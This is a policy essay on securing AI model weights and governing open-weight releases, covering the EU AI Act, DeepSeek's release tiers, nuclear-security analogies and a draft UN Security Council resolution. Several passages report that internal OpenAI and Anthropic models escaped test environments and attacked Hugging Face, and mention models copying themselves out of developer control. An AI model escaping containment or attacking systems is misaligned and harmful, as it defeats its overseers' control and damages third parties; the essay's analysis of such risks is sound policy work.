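Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect those models from theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains how a code of practice specifies the protections, which include access controls, encryption, safeguards against insiders, independent testing and plans for responding to a breach. The code also covers models that copy themselves out of the developer's control.

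That possibility seemed remote until July 2026, when Hugging Face detected an automated attack on its systems and OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes that incident and similar ones at Anthropic. Nobody has reported that any weights left either company. But the models got out of test environments designed to hold them, which is a reason to doubt their developers' assurances that they can keep thieves out.

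Both companies have since slowed some of their work, though neither slowdown was specifically about weights. According to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to finish more safeguards.

Outside judgements of how secure the companies are remain few and rough. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry working towards SL5, gave hers in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She put most leading companies between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, though she thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and some were much lower. By that estimate, a typical company could resist an ordinary hacker but perhaps not a capable crime syndicate or a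 determined employee. She said this was her own assessment, and it is now a year and a half old.

The record of weight thefts is inconclusive. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both can be true, because the clear case is Meta's LLaMA, which the company had given to researchers, so its leak may not count as a theft. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed.

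There is little disagreement that model weights are hard to protect from states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it could take many years. The same paper recommends keeping a model's weights in a small number of buildings, much as the threat-reduction programmes gathered pathogens into fewer laboratories. Theft by a state could also help terrorists, because the government could lose the model or pass it on.

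### How far open-weight models lag behind

Security at the companies protects only the model weights they don't release. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

That same month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that it still lagged. The gap looks wider if one counts the models that companies use internally before selling them, which danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues are far ahead of open-weight models and probably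 pulling away. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in their seeming harmless.

The lag depends on what developers choose to publish as well as what they can build. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in the autumn of 2026 Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to attack computer systems before release. In October China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and its draft might also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. The same month, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

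DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models are among the most popular with hackers, published its own policy on 3 December. It sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

| Tier | How the model compares with others | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
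| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | It passes the safety tests that apply |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by a company committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | Evidence of an ample safety margin, on record inside the company |

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, testers must examine it without the filters that protect its online service, since a downloaded copy will not have them. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that the company will consider releasing L2 models in stages. The committee has at least seven members, all DeepSeek staff, though it can invite outside experts.

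The weakness of this scheme is that its tiers are relative. If a rival publishes a dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's slightly weaker one falls into L1, where the rules are loosest, although its capabilities haven't changed. This has some logic, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

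### What the time is worth

Guarding a uranium store can keep a bomb out of a group's reach for decades, because the group does not get better at enrichment over time. Guarding a closed model's weights keeps its abilities from the group only until somebody publishes an equally capable open model, so the value of guarding them depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

Suppose a company finishes a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software, and an open-weight equivalent will appear four months later. The company shows the flaws its model finds to the software makers, who need one month to fix them. Hospitals need another two months to install the fixes.

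- If nobody steals the weights, the hospitals finish a month before any criminal has a model that good.
- If a thief takes them after the first month, criminals have the model for two months before the hospitals finish.
- If the company tells nobody, the hospitals are unprotected in month four whether or not the weights were safe.

Developers have begun to use the time in this way. Anthropic has made its Mythos Preview model available only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese company Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

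A lag of a few months helps much less against biological weapons, because a government would probably need years to stock new medicines or to make every DNA supplier check its customers. A short lag and a good warning system may therefore be enough for cyberattacks, but for pathogens it matters much more whether anyone publishes a dangerous model at all.

### Whether to limit open releases

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) names Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that refused. Nvidia and Anthropic each had a commercial reason for its position, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

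The main argument for limiting the release of model weights is that a release is final. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who publishes weights cannot revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replies that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. His concern is a good reason to watch who writes the rules, but it does not answer Amodei's point, which DeepSeek acknowledges in its own policy.

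A second argument is that defence may not keep up with attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that openly released, highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. The usual reply is that open models also strengthen defenders, and DeepSeek says openness improves society's ability to protect itself. Barnett and Scher doubt that defenders can keep up, because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. Their argument is more convincing for biology than for software, where a defender with the same model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it.

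Opponents of limits on open models stress what the public would lose. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* holds that government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. Anyone can adapt an open model cheaply, and no government or company can switch it off. These benefits are real, but most of them come from models far below a dangerous threshold, so a narrow limit would preserve nearly all of them. Cato's stronger worry is presumably that a narrow limit would later be broadened.

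Another objection is that a national limit is futile while developers elsewhere keep publishing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the chain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the closest precedent for controlling software across borders is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, to add "intrusion software" to its control list. The objection has weakened since July, because China's draft export ban and Alibaba's decision suggest that Beijing and its companies have their own reasons to hold back the most dangerous models.

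danielms makes a different case, that the urgent danger lies in the companies' internal models, which could start to improve themselves beyond human control. Even if that is right, it does not help with non-state actors, who can download an open-weight model today and have no access to the internal ones.

The hardest practical problem is setting the threshold. Aaron Scher's paper on verification points out that testers cannot yet set an upper bound on what a model can do. A test can show that a model helps a novice make a toxin, but a negative result may only mean that the testers did not prompt it well enough. Someone may also train the model further after its release and bring out abilities that the testers missed. A cautious regulator could require a wide margin, as DeepSeek says it will at L3, but this would sometimes block a harmless model.

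The two sides are closer than the July quarrel suggested. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never sought a ban. The Next Web (2026) reports that he supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes many more American open releases, each after an independent risk evaluation. It would also protect companies that release models regularly from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

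The remaining dispute is mostly over who runs the test and whether failing it blocks the release. For preventing terrorism, an independent tester with the power to block releases seems better, at least for biological risks, because the company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its danger to others.

### Nuclear practices that still fit

Several ways of guarding nuclear material work for closed weights because they control people and buildings, and do not depend on weighing anything.

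Graded protection fits model weights, except that a model's grade should fall once open-weight models can do the same things. Two kilograms of separated plutonium, by contrast, stay in Category I for as long as they exist. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. Regular downgrading would let a company concentrate its security on the few models that still need it.

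The two-person rule for opening vaults fits model weights best. RAND's equivalent at SL3 is approval by several people, so an insider would need an accomplice. A company cannot demand two signatures for each use of a model, because engineers use models all day. But RAND observes that most work does not require reading the whole weight file. The company can therefore reserve the rule for the rare occasions when someone wants to copy or move the weights, or to change who may do so.

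Staff vetting is harder to carry over from nuclear security to AI. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also depends on many foreign engineers it could not replace. She also thinks the nuclear practice of telling workers only what their jobs require would reduce productivity too much. These are further reasons to limit strict checks to the few people with access to the weights.

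Peer review modelled on the IAEA's missions is possible, since RAND already expects outside testers from SL2 upwards and, at SL3, wants an elite external team with access to the system's design. Companies may refuse to show their defences to specialists from a rival or a foreign government, but a national regulator could send its own staff instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher's paper suggests similar resident auditors for AI companies.

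Incident reporting needs a different trigger for model weights than for nuclear material. A nuclear plant reports a problem when its inventory does not match its records, but a company will seldom be able to prove that someone has copied its weights. If the law requires proof, the warning will come too late or never. A company should have to report within a day or two any intrusion into a system that holds the weights of a high-grade model, and any copy it cannot account for from its logs. Many of the reported incidents will turn out to be harmless, so regulators would have to keep the reports confidential and not punish companies that report promptly.

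## What a binding AI resolution would say, and who would support it

Resolution 1540 is the obvious template for a universal AI security mandate because it binds every state. But several of its paragraphs would not work if a drafter only replaced "weapons" with "AI chips" or "model weights".

| Paragraph of Resolution 1540 | The same duty for AI | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no support | No state helps a non-state actor to get AI chips or weights | Governments fund private AI companies and buy from them |
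| 2: criminal prohibitions | Laws forbid non-state actors to develop, possess or use powerful models | Private companies build nearly all of them |
| 3(a): accounting | States require a register of chips and a log of who opens the weights | A log cannot show a copy held elsewhere |
| 3(b): physical protection | Owners guard their data centres and weights | Governments have agreed no common security standard |
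| 3(c) and (d): borders and exports | States license chip exports and stop smuggling | Weights and rented computing power never pass a customs post |
| 4: committee | The Council's members collect and review national reports | One member can block any decision |
| 6: control lists | States list the chips and models they control | No treaty or group of suppliers offers an agreed AI list to copy |

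### The licensing problem

Resolution 1540 requires states to ban private possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but only to control the materials used to make them, so a chemical company can still sell precursors. An AI model cannot be separated into weapon and material, because the same file has both harmless and dangerous uses.

The definition of a non-state actor makes this worse. It covers anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and most countries have no law that either authorises companies to train models or forbids it. If "lawful authority" means specific permission, then OpenAI and Alibaba are non-state actors, and every government would have to ban their work until it had licensed them. If it only means not breaking the law, the clause prohibits nothing in a country without AI laws, so the countries with the weakest rules would find it easiest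 to comply.

A drafter could deal with this in three ways:

- **Individual licences.** A regulator approves each developer before it trains or keeps a powerful model. This is the clearest rule, but a government could use it to favour friendly companies.
- **General authorisation.** The law permits anyone who meets published conditions, such as a security standard. Export-control offices already use general licences for routine shipments.
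- **A definition based on conduct.** The text drops the question of authority and covers anyone who takes chips or weights illegally, or who holds them and intends serious harm.

The definition based on conduct suits model weights, because it follows the nuclear conventions and leaves honest companies alone. General authorisation suits the owners of very large data centres, because there are few of them. Haydn Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules for the most advanced models could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. But a group needs only about 14 chips to run a stolen model, and many universities and small firms own that many. Authorising all of them would overwhelm most regulators, so for small amounts of computing power the resolution should require only that sellers and rental companies know their customers.

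### Nobody has agreed on a list

Resolution 1540 relies on lists that already exist. If a resolution on AI did the same, a state that had listed nothing could claim it had nothing to control. An AI resolution would therefore need an annex with thresholds, but the obvious ones become outdated.

The resolution could define the models it covers by the computing power used to train them. An American order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Belfield explains that governments use such thresholds because they often learn what a model can do only after somebody has trained it. A training run of that size takes about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% efficiency. But OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2 had four years earlier, and Belfield thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030. The largest run would then be 2,000 times the threshold.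 If the Council kept the threshold fixed, it would eventually cover many ordinary models, but raising it to follow the largest runs would exempt models that were just as dangerous as before.

For weights, a better test is what the model can do, as judged by independent testers. A model's entry in the annex would lapse once open-weight models could do the same. For chips, the annex could use the American measure of processing performance and count linked clusters together.

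The annex would need regular updates, and under the 1540 Committee's rules a single member could block any of them. The Council could instead let experts propose changes that take effect after 90 days unless a majority of members object. That would be fast enough for AI, but the permanent members would have to give up their veto over the details of a binding rule, and they have little reason to agree. If every entry expired after two years unless the Council renewed it, the list would stay short, but one hostile member could remove an item by blocking its renewal.

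### A version that might work

With those repairs, the operative paragraphs might look like this:

1. States do not help anyone they know to be seeking controlled chips or weights illegally or for violent purposes.
2. States make it a crime to take, copy or send controlled weights without the owner's consent, to obtain controlled chips by deceiving a licensing office, or to hold either with intent to kill or cause serious damage.
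3. States require the owners of controlled weights and large clusters to meet the security standard in the annex, and independent inspectors check that they do.
4. States license exports of controlled chips and require sellers and rental companies to verify their customers' identity.
5. States quickly warn the countries at risk when a theft or intrusion may have put a controlled model in the wrong hands.
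6. The Council calls upon states to have models tested for dangerous abilities before developers publish the weights.
7. Nothing in the text limits lawful research, trade or civilian use, and states that can help others to comply should do so.
8. A committee measures progress by the share of the world's controlled chips and weights under verified protection.

Paragraph 5, the duty to warn, comes from the 1980 nuclear convention because Resolution 1540 contains no such duty. Paragraph 3 goes further than the 1540 Committee ever has, and many governments would object to it even if their own officials did the inspecting. Paragraph 6 is only a request because a binding limit on open-weight releases would probably prevent the resolution from being adopted.

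The request is also open to a strong counter-argument. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September that his company had used a Chinese AI model to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, because comparable American tools had more restrictions (Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026)). He argued that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself". His company hosts open models and so has an interest in that conclusion, but a rule that left defenders with weaker tools than attackers would make the world less safe.

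### Four routes to a rule

| Route | Who has to agree | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| A new resolution under Chapter VII | Nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no veto | Every UN member |
| Resolution 1540, applied to AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction | Nobody, if a state acts alone; the whole 1540 Committee for a common reading | Every UN member, but only for those weapons |
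| A chip agreement among supplier states | Five or so governments | Any country that wants advanced chips |
| National laws copied informally | Each country's own legislature | Companies and people under that country's law |

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, compares the purpose, powers, governance and cases of non-compliance of agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. Its lessons for AI include strong verification, incentives to take part and ways to keep up with changing technology, but no route to an AI rule does well on all three.

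**A new resolution** would cover the most countries. But if it copied Resolution 1540 closely, it would do badly on all three counts.

Resolution 1540 already covers part of the problem. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Since 2004, the resolution has required every state to forbid non-state actors from developing such weapons, whatever tools they use. It does not clearly oblige governments to make AI companies prevent this. A government could take that step now by putting models with proven biological abilities on its national control list, as "technology" that could help someone design a weapon. The 1540 Committee could then record the measure in that state's matrix without any vote on AI.

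The weapons link also limits this approach, because it excludes most cyberattacks and ordinary chip smuggling. All fifteen members would still have to agree on a shared interpretation, and Russia has already objected to digital subjects.

Belfield's proposed **Secure Chips Agreement** copies Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless it is under international safeguards. An international AI agency would judge which countries complied. The scheme would start with a registry that gives each chip its own number, then add audits of suppliers, security features built into the chips, and finally a refusal to sell large quantities of chips to countries that did not comply.

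Belfield's best argument is that AI chips have few suppliers. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry. Buyers would have a continuing reason to comply because they need each new generation of chips.

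Parts of his case have weakened since he wrote in 2024. He called smuggling relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that it has been large. Old chips have also held their value, so a country or group cut off from new ones could keep using them for longer than he supposed. The agreement aims mainly at states that might train unsafe models, and it would have little effect on a small group unless the compliance rules also made sellers check their customers. Because Taiwan has no seat at the UN and Beijing would object to any treaty that treated it as a state, the suppliers would probably have to settle for parallel national rules.

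**Copying other countries' laws** is the quickest option, and it lets each government correct its own mistakes. But a smuggler or thief can move to a country that hasn't copied them, which has made no commitment that others could enforce.

### Where the permanent members stand

The Council has discussed AI a good deal in 2026. In *Aware but Unwired* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation at New York University found that the permanent members lacked the agreement needed to create even a new subsidiary body or agenda item on AI. It also said the Council had done little to work out when AI amounts to a "threat to the peace", the finding that Chapter VII requires. A draft resolution on AI could not draw on anything as strong as the 1992 declaration on proliferation.

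The clearest statement of positions came on 23 September, when France convened ministers and company chiefs for the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A universal AI security mandate would rest on this argument, which is more convincing for biological weapons, which Resolution 1540 already covers, than for cybercrime.

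**Britain** wants AI models tested, more openness from companies and better defences against misuse. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband spoke of working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" and mentioned Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. That suggests Britain would rather start with G20 standards than with a binding Council resolution.

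The United States is the main obstacle. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI. He said Americans would regulate through their own representatives and other countries should do the same. Six days later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

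The best argument for the American position is that the governments that host the leading developers can regulate them directly, and voters can remove a government that does it badly. An international body would add delay and more vetoes. The argument is weaker for stolen models, because Congress cannot pass laws for the country where a thief runs a copy. Resolution 1540 required each state to write and enforce its own laws and created no global regulator. That is close to what Kratsios asked other countries to do, and the United States co-sponsored the resolution in 2004. The Trump administration might answer that a Chapter VII resolution would make such laws compulsory, and that its committee would soon start giving states instructions. The 1540 Committee's record suggests the second fear is exaggerated.

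**China** says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged the Council to act firmly against misuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal gangs, Xinhua reported, which is close to the purpose of paragraph 2 of the draft. But he also condemned exclusive "small circles" in technology and encouraged open-source development. Beijing would see a Secure Chips Agreement as one of those circles. China would probably accept making it a crime to steal model weights, and reject any annex that copied the American chip thresholds.

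China also sees a wider threat than a theft clause needs to cover. In August a Chinese envoy asked governments to stop violent terrorism, "ethnic separatism" and religious extremism from exploiting new technology (Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026)). A resolution that let each state decide who counted as an extremist could help governments deny AI to peaceful opponents, which is another reason to base the crimes on conduct.

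**Russia** objects to the venue. Its mission said the Western group dominates the Council and would try to impose a self-serving approach on everyone, at the expense of more inclusive specialised forums, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). This objection is not very persuasive from Russia, which can veto any resolution, but it is much more so from the 178 UN members without a Council seat in a given year.

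### The fear of a technology cartel

Russia took its own text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Russian site CNews (2026) reports that the Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, adopted it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it. The text calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. It leaves out military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, but Assembly resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations.

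The vote shows that suspicion of a cartel is common, though fewer countries backed the text than opposed it or abstained. Some of those worries predate the current dispute. The Stimson Center describes fear of being left behind as a recurring theme among developing countries in the Council's September 2025 AI debate.

The strongest argument on this side is that a security rule can turn into a permanent ranking of countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members to go without nuclear weapons. If the countries that already have the best AI also write the list of controlled items, they can protect their companies' lead in the name of counter-terrorism. Belfield concedes that critics would compare his chip agreement to the treaty, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it.

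Supporters of a mandate can reply that a rule against theft and misuse takes nothing from any government, and that poorer countries have fewer means to recover from an attack. This reply holds for paragraphs 2 and 5 of the draft but is weaker for paragraph 4, because governments can refuse export licences. A fair text would set a deadline for licence decisions and require written reasons, so that a country could tell a security objection from a commercial one.

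India holds both views. At the Council's open debate on 24 November, its ambassador called misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", but also warned against technology denial and deeper inequality (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)). India took much the same position on Resolution 1540 in 2004.

### What diplomacy produced in 2026

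The Council's meeting of 11 September marked 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington. Members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a statement is not binding, but it needs the consent of all fifteen members. If they struggled over its wording, they are unlikely to agree soon on a resolution that requires states to pass criminal laws.

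Before presiding over the November debate, Latvia said that the Council does not intend to set global rules for AI and that this task belongs to the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). Latvia and Greece also set up an informal group of experts on emerging threats. At the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

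The Assembly has two new AI bodies, neither of which can bind a state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all governments the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July, lets them all take part in discussions. The panel could help with the annex, because many governments would trust a list more if it did not come from the United States or China. The Dialogue would be a good place to share a draft early and so avoid the complaints about private bargaining that Resolution 1540 attracted.

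The smallest step, an incident channel between the United States and China, may be the most useful. Before Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, their governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, Reuters reported in *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. After the meeting, the United States announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. If the two governments used the channel to report stolen model weights as well as runaway systems, they would be carrying out paragraph 5 of the draft between themselves. As with Resolution 1540, the permanent members, above all the United States and China, would have to agree before a binding resolution could pass.

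Much of the year's alarm, however, was about other risks. A mandate against non-state actors would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no theft by terrorists, so governments worried mainly about losing control of AI may prefer to work on rules for testing.

France would probably vote for the full draft, and perhaps Britain would too, but the United States would probably veto it. A shorter text, with only the crime of stealing weights, the duty to warn and an offer of help to poorer countries, would have a better chance because it would leave out the regulator that Washington would reject and the chip list that Beijing would resent. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 also won votes by cutting contested phrases, but these cuts would greatly weaken an AI resolution, because the security standard and the checks on chip buyers are the parts that would make a theft harder.
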